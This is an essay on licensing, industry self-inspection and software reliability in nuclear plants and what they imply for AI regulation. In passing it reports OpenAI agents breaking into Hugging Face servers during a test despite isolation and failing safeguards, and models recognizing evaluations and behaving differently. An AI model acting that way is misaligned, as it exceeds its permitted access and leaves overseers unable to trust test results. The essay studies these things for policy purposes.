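In 1989 the NRC added a combined license, which covers both construction and operation. The company lists in advance the inspections, tests and analyses it will carry out and the results that will count as passing. The NRC lets the plant operate only after verifying that it has met those criteria, and opponents can get a hearing at that stage only by showing that the plant has not met them or will not. The company can also use a design the NRC has already certified, or a site it has already approved, and nobody can reopen the questions settled in those reviews. The NRC's *Combined License Applications for New Reactors* says that the license lasts 40 years and that the NRC can renew it for another 20. Third Way's *New Nuclear Reactor Licensing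 101* says that 98 percent of the operating plants came through the older route. The exceptions are the two newest reactors, Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia.

An operating license includes technical specifications, which state the conditions a plant must meet to run and what the company must do when the plant doesn't meet them. Under the standard wording for many American plants, a company has 72 hours to repair a broken diesel generator. If it misses that deadline, it must stop the chain reaction within 6 hours and bring the reactor to a cold shutdown within 36. These requirements apply without an inspector having to notice the problem or argue that it is serious. The NRC can also order a plant to shut down if the company breaks the rules or the agency thinks the plant is unsafe.

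### What a license attaches to

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *List of Power Reactor Units* gives each reactor's license number, its operator, and its distance and direction from a nearby town. The operators' names are the least reliable part. The version last updated in February 2025 lists three companies as operators of the Beaver Valley, Davis-Besse and Perry plants, although Vistra had bought all three plants a year earlier. The error matters little, because the list still correctly places Davis-Besse 21 miles from Toledo, and the NRC has inspectors at the plant.

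A reactor also depends on fuel that few companies can supply. Natural uranium contains too little uranium-235 for American reactors, so it has to be enriched, and the NRC lists only three companies that make reactor fuel. Owners typically replace part of the fuel every 18 to 24 months, so a company that escaped its regulator would still need new fuel from licensed suppliers.

These features reinforce each other, because a regulator can identify the operator from the site, inspect the site in person, and trace the fuel to both the site and the operator.

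### Hostages of each other

When there are few operators, they can also police one another. In October 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island, a presidential commission told the nuclear industry to set and enforce its own standards of excellence. That December, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

The title of political scientist Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* describes the position of nuclear companies, since an accident at one plant could turn the public and the government against all of them. Public support for nuclear energy fell from 69 percent in 1977 to 46 percent in 1979, according to Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*.

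A made-up example shows why this gives companies a reason to inspect each other. Suppose a serious accident anywhere would cost every company $1 billion, and one badly run plant adds a 1 in 100 chance of such an accident each year. That plant costs each of the other 20 companies an average of $10 million a year, or $200 million in total, about twice INPO's 2010 budget. In an industry of 10,000 companies, each might face the same expected loss, but most would be tempted to let others pay for inspections, and it would be hard to notice who had stopped cooperating.

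The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) as a possible model for oil companies. It found that around 2010, INPO inspected each site every two years with a team of about 20 people. Roughly a third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. The team prepared for two weeks, then spent two weeks at the plant, where it examined operations, maintenance, engineering and training and watched operators handle simulated emergencies.

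INPO then graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president gathered the utilities' chief executives in private and revealed every grade. An executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain why on the spot, and a 5 triggered a shutdown. The industry's insurer could see the grades and charged lower premiums for the best plants. The insurer would also have considered dropping any company that left INPO, but none ever did. INPO matched industry salaries, which helped it keep inspectors who knew as much as the people they inspected.

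At Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, this pressure helped to remove the people responsible for safety problems, but shutting down the plant took a government order. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported widespread problems there, including employees asleep on the job. INPO scheduled more inspections and sent letters, but the owner did not fix the problems. More than two years later, in March 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. A panel convened by INPO then condemned the owner's recovery plan, and several top executives lost their jobs.

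The NRC still does its own inspections. In 1991 the GAO, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, found no evidence that the NRC relied on INPO's evaluations instead. The two now cooperate on training through an accreditation program that INPO runs and the NRC oversees. *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026) reports that INPO has 300 staff and about 60 people on loan, and collects performance data continuously. Nearly 70 percent of the stations it monitors are in the category that needs the least attention.

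How much INPO improved safety is hard to say. The National Commission partly credits INPO for a large fall in emergency shutdowns since the 1980s, but Wellock links the same fall to plants' use of PRA. The NRC was also changing its inspections during those years. INPO's regular reviews did not prevent some six years of corrosion at Davis-Besse. The Union of Concerned Scientists has asked whether INPO can be impartial when the industry pays for it, and outsiders cannot easily judge this because INPO keeps its grades private.

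David Victor, a policy professor who sits on INPO's advisory board, points out in the Los Angeles Times that a few firms control most of the market for the most advanced AI systems, which the United States and China dominate. He thinks this concentration would help AI companies police each other, and that waiting could make this harder as new firms enter.

An accident at one AI company may hurt its rivals less than an accident at one nuclear utility hurt the others. Most electric utilities in 1979 had a local monopoly, so an accident in Pennsylvania did not win customers for a utility in Ohio. When an AI company has an accident, its customers can move to a rival the same day, and its rivals share the loss only if the public or the government blames the whole industry. AI companies also have more to hide from each other, since an engineer visiting from a rival could learn how a company trains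 its models, whereas the utilities bought similar reactors from a few manufacturers.

These obstacles may shrink after a serious accident. The National Commission notes that before Three Mile Island, the nuclear industry was also fragmented, and officials described each utility as "an island unto itself." The accident made the companies willing to work together, so they did not meet this condition from the start. If the AI industry also waits for a major accident before cooperating, that accident could be worse than Three Mile Island.

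### What a regulator would license

The NRC approves reactor designs and sites, licenses plants, and separately licenses the people who work the controls. An AI regulator could also issue more than one kind of license, and each would give it a different kind of control.

A license for a training run would resemble a construction permit. A large run uses a lot of computing power, so a regulator could identify it and step in before the model exists. But AI development has no clear equivalent of loading fuel, the point after which a finished reactor can melt. A model can act as soon as its developer connects it to tools. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were taking part in a test, so a license required only for public release would not have covered them.

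A license for the model would be closer to an operating license, but the regulator would need a rule for deciding when a modified model counts as a new one. Under European Commission guidelines adopted in 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Fine-tuning on 6,000 examples, which was enough to make GPT-4o give misaligned answers on unrelated subjects, uses a tiny fraction of that. The nuclear rule on plant changes, 10 CFR 50.59, is based on a change's effects on safety instead of its size, but AI developers often can't predict how a modification will affect safety.

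A regulator could avoid this problem by licensing the developer. One license would then cover all of a company's models, including updates and internal use. The NRC already makes a similar judgment when it considers whether an applicant is competent to run a plant. The drawback is that approving a company's staff and procedures gives less assurance about any particular model.

Deployers, such as a hospital or a bank that builds a service on another company's model, know what they will use it for, which makes realistic testing easier. But they usually can't see inside the model or correct it, and there may be millions of them. There are even more users. A government could license people who want access to especially dangerous abilities, as it licenses pilots, but this works only while the developer controls who can use the model.

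For a closed model, whose weights stay on the developer's computers, the developer is the strongest candidate for the role of operator. It controls training, updates and access, so a regulator with authority over the developer can influence all three.

### Whom the current laws cover

Current laws mostly take this approach, identifying powerful models by the number of arithmetic operations, such as additions or multiplications, used to train them.

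| Law | Who is covered | Computing threshold | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most powerful | Extra duties presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Duties on new models began in August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers, with extra duties if revenue exceeds $500 million a year | More than 10²⁶ | In force since January 2026 |
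| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million a year | More than 10²⁶ | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |

Illinois's SB 315 is a further state measure aimed at frontier developers.

None of the three laws in the table requires a developer to get a regulator's approval before training or releasing a model. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, and all frontier developers to report serious incidents. The EU requires a company to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed, or will cross, its threshold. New York will require large developers to register. These rules help a government know which developers to contact, as reactor regulators also needed to, but they don't let it stop a developer from operating by withholding a license.

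The EU law reaches furthest, since it applies to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever the company is based. It also puts duties on businesses that use AI for sensitive purposes such as hiring, although most of those duties have not yet taken effect. The two state laws put no duties on deployers or users.

Fairly few models exceed the thresholds, but the number is growing. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, had identified more than 30 models above 10²⁵ operations by June 2025, and far fewer above 10²⁶. These are estimates, because developers rarely publish how much computing power they used. The revenue test in the state laws keeps the number of heavily regulated companies low, but it could also let a well-funded startup escape most of the duties if it trained an extremely capable model before selling anything.

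### When the weights are public

A license also has to give the regulator some power after approval. The NRC could order Peach Bottom to shut down years after licensing it. If a developer publishes a model's weights, a government can fine the developer, ban the next release or order websites to remove the file, but it can't shut down the copies that people have already downloaded, so its control over those copies ends with the decision to allow publication.

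The regulator would therefore have to get that decision right the first time, using tests that the model may recognize as tests. It would also be approving every later modification by people it will never identify, including the removal of the model's refusals.

This would matter less if open-weight models were far behind the leading closed ones, because governments and companies could prepare for each new ability before it became freely available. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the gap was about four months. By comparison, the president's 2025 order gives the NRC up to 18 months to decide on an application for a new reactor. If a regulator took that long to review a closed model and the gap stayed the same, an equally capable open-weight model would be available more than a year before the decision.

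The four-month figure is an average across many tests, and open-weight models may do worse on unfamiliar work than their scores suggest. Some developers train their models on the answers of closed ones, so the gap could also widen if the leading companies restricted access. But a licensing system that slowed only the closed models would narrow the gap.

A regulator still has some control over publication, because leading open-weight models usually require large training runs and few developers release them. A government could require those developers to get approval before they publish. But several of the most important are Chinese, so an American licensing requirement would not bind them, and people in the United States could still download their models.

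### Whether chips can stand in for uranium

One reply is to regulate what developers need instead of what they produce. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several treat advanced computer chips as the counterpart of fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction, and propose limiting who can buy the chips.

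The comparison holds up well for the largest training runs. Suppose a developer wants to perform 10²⁶ operations in 90 days using Nvidia's H100, a chip released in 2022. Each chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, of which a training run might achieve 40 percent. The developer would need

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 90 × 86,400) ≈ 32,000 chips,

where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. With cooling and other equipment, they would draw about 45 megawatts, as much as more than 35,000 American homes. A project of that size is hard to hide, and few companies can make such chips. A Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of them, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells.

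Chips are harder to control than uranium in other ways. Reactor fuel contains too little uranium-235 for a bomb, so inspectors can learn a lot about a country's intentions by measuring how far it has enriched its uranium. Inspecting a chip gives no comparable evidence, because the same chip can train a weather model or a system that finds security flaws. A developer can also rent chips in another country without owning any. Hatz notes that critics of the nuclear analogy argue that AI is digital and hard to detect, and that private companies play a large role in it.

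The more important difference is that a reactor needs new fuel for as long as it runs, so a government can stop it by cutting off the supply. By contrast, a trained model needs far fewer chips to run than to train, and many open-weight models run on a single server. Chip controls can delay the next powerful model and limit how many copies someone can run at once, but they do little to stop a small group from using a model that already exists.

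The computing power needed to reach a given level of language ability also keeps falling. Researchers have estimated that better methods have cut it by roughly a factor of three each year. If that continues, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁵ in about two years. Better designs have also reduced the uranium a nuclear weapon needs, but physics sets a minimum, and nobody has found an equivalent minimum for AI.

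The largest runs are still worth tracking, as supporters of chip controls can argue, because new dangers will tend to appear there first and even a few months' warning lets people fix software flaws or strengthen other defenses. But tracking them doesn't keep the number of operators small. To keep covering models as capable as today's best, a regulator would have to lower its threshold by a factor of three every year. Within five years the threshold would fall from 10²⁶ operations to about 4 × 10²³, which a developer could perform in 90 days with about 130 of the same chips. Many companies and universities could afford that.

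## Software and machine learning inside nuclear plants

Nuclear regulators have already had to deal with software, whose failures they could not work out from physics. Most existing plants first monitored and controlled their reactors with analog equipment, such as relays and amplifiers. As this equipment aged, manufacturers stopped stocking spare parts, and owners wanted to replace it with computers, which also hold their calibration better. Because the regulators and the hazard stayed the same, the dispute that followed is a fairly clean test of how well nuclear regulation works for software.

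### Why software is unlike a pump

Pumps fail because parts wear out or break, but every fault in a program is there from the start, as Butler and Finelli point out in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. A program that mishandles a certain combination of readings will do so every time. Engineers still talk about the probability of failure because nobody knows when that combination will next occur.

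Spare copies of a computer give little protection against software faults. Four pumps rarely break in the same minute, but four computers running the same program on the same readings will make the same mistake. In the beta-factor model, beta is the fraction of a component's failures that also affect its copies, and for such a fault it is close to 1. The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds after launch in 1996 because its main and backup guidance computers ran the same software and shut down for the same reason.

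A pipe that is thicker than necessary can tolerate an error in the calculated pressure, but engineers can't protect against software faults by overbuilding. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that software fails on specific, non-obvious combinations of events, and usually not from too much of a stress that engineers could measure and allow for.

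Removing software faults brings diminishing returns because the faults that appear most often are fixed first. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, cites data on large IBM systems in which about a third of the faults would each appear only about once in 5,000 years of running. A program with 1,000 such faults would fail about once every five years, and fixing any one of them would barely change that rate.

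### The dispute over digital controls

In 1992 the NRC's staff drafted a position that treated software design errors as a credible way for several safety systems to fail at once. For each event in its plant's safety analysis, a company had to assume that the shared software failed at the same time. If that would disable a safety function, the plant needed a different way to perform it that was unlikely to fail for the same reason. Operators in the control room could be the backup if they had enough time and information. New plants also needed separate manual controls for the most important safety functions.

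The industry and the NRC disagreed about the criteria, and the NRC reviewed most proposals case by case. After a workshop in 1993 failed to produce a consensus, it asked the National Research Council, which advises the federal government, for help. The Council's *Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (1997) found no insurmountable barriers to digital controls. It also concluded that neither controlling how people write software nor checking the finished program seemed fully satisfactory for safety-critical systems.

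The National Research Council committee doubted some of the NRC's tests for whether two systems were different enough. Under guidelines from 1996, the NRC could accept two digital systems that did the same job if they came from different vendors. The committee called this "nameplate" diversity and recommended that the NRC not rely on it. Several experiments had compared programs written separately to the same requirements, and in all of them the programs failed together more often than chance would explain.

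In one of these experiments, 27 programmers had to calculate an angle from three points. Eight had trouble when the points lay on a straight line, although they had used different methods and made different mistakes. Some inputs are harder to handle, so unrelated errors can affect the same cases. The National Research Council also describes a 1990 test in which four of five mathematics packages, written separately and in different programming languages, gave −4/3 for a problem whose answer was 4/3. Language models that choose the same wrong answers on exams are a newer example of this pattern.

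Functional diversity is a stronger protection. One system might shut the reactor down when pressure is too high, and another when the core produces too many neutrons, so a mistake in handling pressure readings would affect only one of them. Canada required its power reactors to have two independent and diverse shutdown systems, and its regulator warned in 1996 that using software in both could undermine that diversity.

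The dispute continued long after the committee reported. Common-cause failure was the first item in the NRC's 2016 plan to modernize its digital rules. In 2023 the commissioners let companies use risk estimates to argue that a system needs no diverse automatic backup. An analyst can make this argument without knowing how reliable the software is, by assuming that it always fails when needed and checking whether the plant would still be safe enough.

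### Sizewell B

Britain faced the same problem at Sizewell B, a reactor in Suffolk that started up in 1995. According to Hansard (1989), the official record of Parliament, the design included a computerized primary protection system against all faults and a secondary system without computers against the more likely ones. The Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, then the British regulator, would not let the software operate until the plant's owner made an acceptable safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. In Hansard's *Sizewell B*, a minister said the inspectorate wanted proof that the software was produced to an excellent standard, an independent assessment of the design and comprehensive tests.

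The primary system ran on about 100,000 lines of code. The original plan allowed it to fail on at most 1 in 10,000 demands, meaning occasions when the plant needs it to act. Analysts used a tool called MALPAS to check the code mathematically, but they could not analyze some of the more complex parts. Testers also ran the system extensively, though not on a representative sample of real demands. According to Littlewood, experts concluded that the evidence supported a claim of only 1 failure in 1,000 demands. Re-examining the safety case for the whole plant showed that this was enough.

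The safety case could absorb a tenfold cut partly because the software was not the only protection. The secondary system was hard-wired and much simpler. Littlewood shows how such a pairing can support a strong claim without assuming that the two systems fail independently. He asks how likely it is that the simple system has any design flaw at all, and assumes the worst if it does, namely that it fails whenever the primary system fails. Then

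P(both fail) = P(primary fails) × P(secondary has a flaw).

If the primary system fails on 1 in 1,000 demands and there is a 1 in 100 chance that the secondary system has a flaw, both fail on 1 in 100,000 demands. This calculation assumes that the two probabilities are unrelated, which is easier to believe than that the two systems fail independently, because whether a flaw exists doesn't depend on how hard a particular demand is. But the argument works only if the secondary system is simple enough for someone to show that it is probably flawless.

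Britain has kept this approach for Hinkley Point C, now under construction in Somerset. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (2022) inspected a tool used to develop the plant's protection software to see whether it met the standard of "production excellence." Modern Power Systems' *Atkins to verify Hinkley Point C protection software* describes plans to use MALPAS again to check the code.

### What 46,000 successful tests can prove

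If a system fails on a fraction *p* of demands, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with 99 percent confidence that it fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands, testers need so many successes that a system exactly that bad would manage them only 1 time in 100:

(1 − 0.0001)ⁿ = 0.01, so *n* = ln 0.01 ÷ ln 0.9999 ≈ 46,000.

Supporting a claim of no more than 1 failure in 1,000 demands takes about 4,600 tests without a failure. If the system fails and someone repairs it, Littlewood's cautious advice is to treat it as a new program and start counting again, because the repair may have introduced a worse fault. Engineers tested the Sizewell B software on 46,000 demands, but only after the plant had its license.

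Such a test is possible for a reactor because the protection system acts rarely and the reliability claimed for it is modest, but not for software that has to work continuously and almost never fail. Butler and Finelli of NASA considered an aircraft system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight. Testers running a single copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see one failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait 114 years. Littlewood and Strigini give the rule of thumb that, with no other evidence, a system that has run for some number of hours without failing has only a 50 percent chance of running for the same number again without failing.

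Some engineers think this pessimism goes too far. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that measuring reliability is practical in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all, and that companies that only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. Sizewell B seems to support him, but the engineers there could describe the conditions of use in advance. A protection system responds to events such as pipe breaks and power surges, and testers can simulate many versions of each. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability always refers to a particular environment, and that they knew of no way to use tests in one environment to predict reliability in another.

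### The same arithmetic for AI

An AI developer can run 46,000 tests in a day, but making them independent is much harder. Suppose a developer writes 500 questions and words each one 92 ways. If the model handles every version of a question in the same way, the 46,000 tests provide only as much evidence as 500 and support a claim of about 1 failure in 110.

The bigger problem is that the tests may not cover all the conditions in which a model is used. Suppose they represent 99 percent of its uses, and the model passes every test. On the other 1 percent, which nobody anticipated, it fails 1 time in 10. Its true failure rate is then at least 1 in 1,000, ten times the rate the tests seemed to rule out, and another million tests of the same kind would not reveal this.

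Developers can make their tests more like real use by drawing them from records of real requests. But those records don't cover new tools or attackers who change their methods, and a model may recognize a test and behave differently.

Someone must also judge whether the model passed. Testers can easily tell whether a protection system sent the shutdown signal, but the safety of a long answer about drug doses is often a matter of opinion, and developers commonly use another model to decide. If the judge approves 1 bad answer in 100, a record of 46,000 passes is weaker evidence than the formula implies.

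### What nuclear regulators accept

The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, UK Office for Nuclear Regulation and US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published their main joint statement on AI, the nonbinding *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, in 2024. It sorts uses of AI by how serious a failure would be and how much the system does on its own.

| If the AI fails | People can check its output first | It acts with little or no checking |
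|---|---|---|
| Little or no effect on safety | Most freedom to use it | More upkeep, since people have less time to step in |
| Could seriously affect safety | Thorough checks, for example when AI helps design or maintain safety systems | The AI has to work, or sturdier systems have to limit the harm, as with AI in reactor control or protection |

The three regulators write that no method exists to quantify how likely an AI component is to fail. Analysts therefore have no figure to put into a fault tree. The regulators also think that most AI systems are too complex for testing alone to give significant assurance. They suggest getting assurance from the surrounding design, by having conventional equipment limit the AI's inputs and outputs. They think it would be "very challenging" to justify using AI at all where failure would be most serious, although better verification methods may change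 this.

They say low-risk uses can still cause harm. In one example, an AI system analyzes maintenance records for a plant's turbine and recommends less maintenance. The turbine then shuts down unexpectedly more often, which forces more emergency shutdowns of the reactor. They are less concerned about a system that handles radioactive material in a sealed box, because the risk of damaging the box may be tiny compared with the benefit of keeping workers away from the radiation.

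Companies are adopting AI faster than governments are writing rules for it. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (Verma and Williams, 2025) reports that people are using or studying AI for reactor core design, maintenance planning and autonomous operation. Ontario Power Generation developed a chat assistant with Microsoft. Verma and Williams also worry about undocumented uses, such as engineers writing technical reports with a chatbot.

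Attitudes had warmed by 2026. One session at the NRC's annual conference in March discussed the idea that AI would "redefine operational boundaries." Bye (2026), in *AI and Operational Boundaries*, recalls that a few years earlier nobody would even mention AI in connection with nuclear plants. Bye is a researcher at the Halden project in Norway, which studies how people and technology work together in plants, and he does not speak for a regulator. He separates two kinds of use:

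- Work away from the controls, such as planning maintenance or searching reports of past incidents. He thinks that searching reports raises no regulatory concerns while engineers have time to study the results.
- Work that affects the plant in real time. Advice to operators raises many open questions, and emergency shutdown "does not seem ready" for AI, since the industry has been wary even of ordinary software there.

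Bye notes that AI engineers may be pleased with 94 percent accuracy, whereas nuclear process control needs failure rates of around one in a million. He is more optimistic about small trained algorithms than about language models, partly because a small algorithm gives the same output for the same input. But engineers can make a language model repeatable too. The important difference is that a controller that reads one water level and moves one valve has far fewer possible inputs and outputs than a language model, so testers can cover much more of what it might do.

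### One component, two jobs

Suppose a neural network reads a plant's instruments and detects 94 percent of cooling-water leaks. If it alone triggered the emergency shutdown, it would miss 6 leaks in 100, which is 60 times the failure rate that experts accepted for the Sizewell B software.

Now suppose that it only advises the operators, while a conventional system shuts down the reactor and starts the emergency pumps. The main danger is that operators believe a wrong diagnosis and turn the pumps off, as the operators at Three Mile Island cut back the cooling when they misread their instruments. If they do so 1 time in 100 when the network misses a leak, its errors defeat the cooling in

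0.06 × 0.01 = 0.0006

of leaks, or 6 in 10,000. If the conventional system fails on 1 demand in 1,000, the network adds 60 percent to that risk. This is much better than letting it control the shutdown, but the improvement comes entirely from the operators' skepticism. The three regulators warn that people may stop checking a system that usually works well. If operators followed the wrong advice 1 time in 5, the cooling would fail in about 13 leaks in 1,000, and the network would cause 12 of those failures.

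Engineers could also let the network order a shutdown but never block one. The network could then miss a leak without causing harm, because the conventional system would still respond. The problem would be false alarms. If the network checks the plant every second and wrongly orders a shutdown once in a million checks, it will cause about 32 unnecessary shutdowns a year, whereas most American plants have fewer than one. The network would therefore still have to be extremely reliable, but its mistakes would mostly cost money, and engineers could count them.

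### When the AI system is the whole product

Confining a component works in a nuclear plant because the component has few possible outputs, simple equipment can detect the dangerous ones, and the plant has a known safe response. The shutdown system's safe response is to insert the control rods and keep the cooling pumps running.

A chat assistant has none of these advantages. It can produce almost any text, and deciding whether a passage of chemistry is dangerous takes nearly as much knowledge as writing it, so developers use other models as filters. The second system at Sizewell B was simple enough that engineers could hope to show it had no flaws, but nobody can say that about a language model. The second factor in Littlewood's formula, the probability that the second system has a flaw, is therefore close to 1, and adding the filter barely lowers the failure probability the formula gives.

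Confinement is more realistic for a service with a narrow purpose. A bank could let an AI agent handle customers' requests while ordinary code blocks every transfer except those between a customer's own accounts. Programmers could check that code thoroughly, perhaps prove it correct, and it would block the other transfers however badly the model behaved. The agent could still give bad financial advice, just as the adviser in the control room could mislead the operators.

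The same method fails when an agent can write and run its own programs, because even a short list of permitted tools then includes one that can do almost anything a computer can. Isolating the computer does not always solve this problem, as the Hugging Face attack showed.

Confinement also hurts an AI developer's business much more than a utility's. A nuclear plant can keep selling electricity if the AI in its control room only gives advice or is switched off. Customers pay for a general-purpose model's range of abilities, and limiting the model to a few outputs that simple equipment could check would remove most of that range.

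## Proposals to regulate AI on the nuclear model

A nuclear plant can use a neural network that nobody fully understands, because conventional equipment will still shut down the reactor if the network is wrong. Regulating AI companies like reactor operators would require some other substitute for the missing knowledge. Premise 4 is that no substitute exists. Candidates in recent proposals include government agencies, industry inspectors, outside evaluators and written arguments that a system is safe.

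### A government agency

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked a Senate subcommittee for a new agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability and could revoke those licenses. He also wanted safety standards, including tests of whether a model could copy itself onto other computers, and audits by independent experts. Six days later, he and two other OpenAI founders proposed an international body like the IAEA that could inspect the most advanced projects and limit how widely companies deployed their systems. They would have exempted less capable projects from licenses and audits.

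Altman's plan relies on there being few enough developers for regulators to find, and on tests showing how a model will behave in use. Regulators can still find the leading developers, but test results have become less reliable since 2023 because newer models more often detect that they are being tested.

Taking a license away requires less knowledge than granting one. The NRC shut down Peach Bottom in 1987 because of how the plant's staff behaved, without needing a new analysis of the reactor. An AI agency could likewise suspend a company whose agents had broken into someone else's servers, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, even if it couldn't predict what the company's next model would do. This power only helps with failures that people notice and survive, and only while the developer still controls the weights.

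Altman later turned against prior approval. In May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring government permission before companies release powerful AI would be "disastrous." After the incidents of summer 2026, Lehane (2026) wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI now wants Congress to pass mandatory national safety requirements based on what a model can do, and will support state laws until then. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act relies on published safety frameworks and incident reports. *AI #179 Part 2*, by thezvi, describes it as a federal version of the California and New York laws.

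Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who oversaw federal regulation in the Obama White House, wants a dedicated agency and offers 16 tentative notes on its design in *The AI Regulatory Commission* (2026). The commission should be able to investigate companies, demand regular reports, write rules, impose fines and issue emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats. He marks two other powers, licensing and making AI companies pay for the agency, as "not clear". The NRC is a precedent for the second, since it collects nearly all of its budget in fees from the companies it regulates.

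Most of these powers require only that the agency know whom to investigate, and investigations could produce some of the knowledge that regulators lack. Sunstein's suggestion that the commission might generally have to consider costs and benefits when it makes rules is harder to apply. Suppose a rule costs $2 billion a year and might prevent a disaster costing $1 trillion. The rule would be worth its cost if it lowered the yearly chance of that disaster by more than 0.2 percentage points, but nobody can say whether it would. The commission could justify rules against common, measurable harms much more easily than rules against the rare disasters that prompted the comparison with reactors.

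Sunstein would also like the commissioners to be independent of the president to reduce political pressure, but he thinks recent Supreme Court decisions probably prevent this. He suggests a president could publicly promise not to fire commissioners without cause, though no court would enforce the promise. President Trump opposes government regulation of AI, so a commission under his control might not use these powers.

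### Inspectors from the industry

David Victor, the policy professor who advises INPO, argues in the Los Angeles Times that INPO worked because it concentrated on learning about new risks and spreading the lessons. He treats this as a separate job from making binding rules and punishing companies that break them, and says INPO did not confuse the two. An organization of this kind can start without a complete list of failures, which makes it better suited to AI than a licensing system that needs one.

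In KPBS's *What can nuclear power's past tell us about AI safety?*, Victor limits the comparison by distinguishing the risks of operating a technology from those of inventing it. Genetic engineering carries risks of invention, because an altered organism can escape from the laboratory that made it. He thinks the nuclear industry's experience is mostly about operation, so AI regulators should look to other industries for ways to govern invention. This leaves a large gap in the nuclear model, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test.

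Victor's proposal also needs a condition beyond the five: companies must expect the government to step in if they fail. He says almost all successful self-regulation has had this threat behind it. His example is American electricity companies, which organized to keep the grid reliable after a huge blackout in the Northeast because they feared stricter government rules. Their voluntary standards did not prevent another blackout in August 2003, which cut power to about 50 million people, and Congress made the standards mandatory two years later. At Peach Bottom, too, INPO's criticism had little effect until the NRC ordered the shutdown. Victor sees little sign that the federal government is willing to regulate AI, and calls this a "huge, huge risk" for the industry and the public.

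Trade secrets are another obstacle. Utilities lend their best engineers, but Victor expects AI companies to be reluctant to do so, and he proposes hiring people who worry about AI safety and paying them well. Hatz describes a related finding by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who studied American cooperation on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Ding found that more complex technologies required more trust between the two sides, because sharing them risked exposing sensitive information. AI companies that compete directly would probably find it easier to share reports of failures than details of how they train models.

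Demis Hassabis, who leads Google's AI work, outlined a different system of self-regulation in July 2026, modeled on parts of the financial industry. The main American example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that writes rules for stockbrokers and can fine or expel them. Federal law requires most brokers to join, and a government agency supervises the organization. A similar arrangement for AI would use the industry's expertise, and companies couldn't avoid inspection by refusing to join. But it would need an act of Congress, whereas the utilities set up INPO themselves.

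### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies coordinate the pace of development, and that governments cooperate. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic unilaterally committed to admitting the evaluators, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

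Embedded evaluators could get the deep access that METR says ordinary pre-release tests don't provide. They could look at a model's training data, see how staff use the model before release, and read alerts from monitoring systems. The model might still recognize a test, but evaluators would have more evidence from outside tests.

Victor compares these AI evaluators to INPO but says they lack the independence they need. A resident inspector has a legal right to be at the reactor, while an evaluator invited by a company could lose access after an unwelcome report. Legal access was not enough at Davis-Besse, where the resident inspector knew about the acid deposits and did not pursue them. The NRC limits inspectors to seven years at one plant, partly to keep them from becoming too close to its staff, and AI evaluators would need a similar rule.

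Six companies made a weaker commitment at the White House on September 29, 2026. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia promised to "self-police" their AI development, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. The Associated Press reported that the voluntary accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board.

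An auditor needs a standard to audit against. Financial auditors compare a company's books with accounting rules that the company didn't write, but no comparable rules define how safe an AI model must be. Under the accord, an auditor could check whether a company followed its own procedures, for example whether its monitoring was switched on during a test. This would be useful, since several safeguards failed in the Hugging Face attack, but a company with inadequate procedures could still pass.

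### Redundancy like a reactor's

In October 2026 David Robinson resigned from OpenAI and explained why in an Atlantic essay, *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*, which urges AI companies to operate more like nuclear plants or airports. He had overseen the safety reports for 12 model launches and led the drafting of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-OpenAI engineer says AI needs layers of safety, like nuclear plants*.

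The headline of Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* makes a stronger claim than David Robinson does in the passages the article quotes. Tom's Hardware notes that he wrote about OpenAI's culture, not about rules. A week later, in WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), he described redundancy as something government could "make an expectation."

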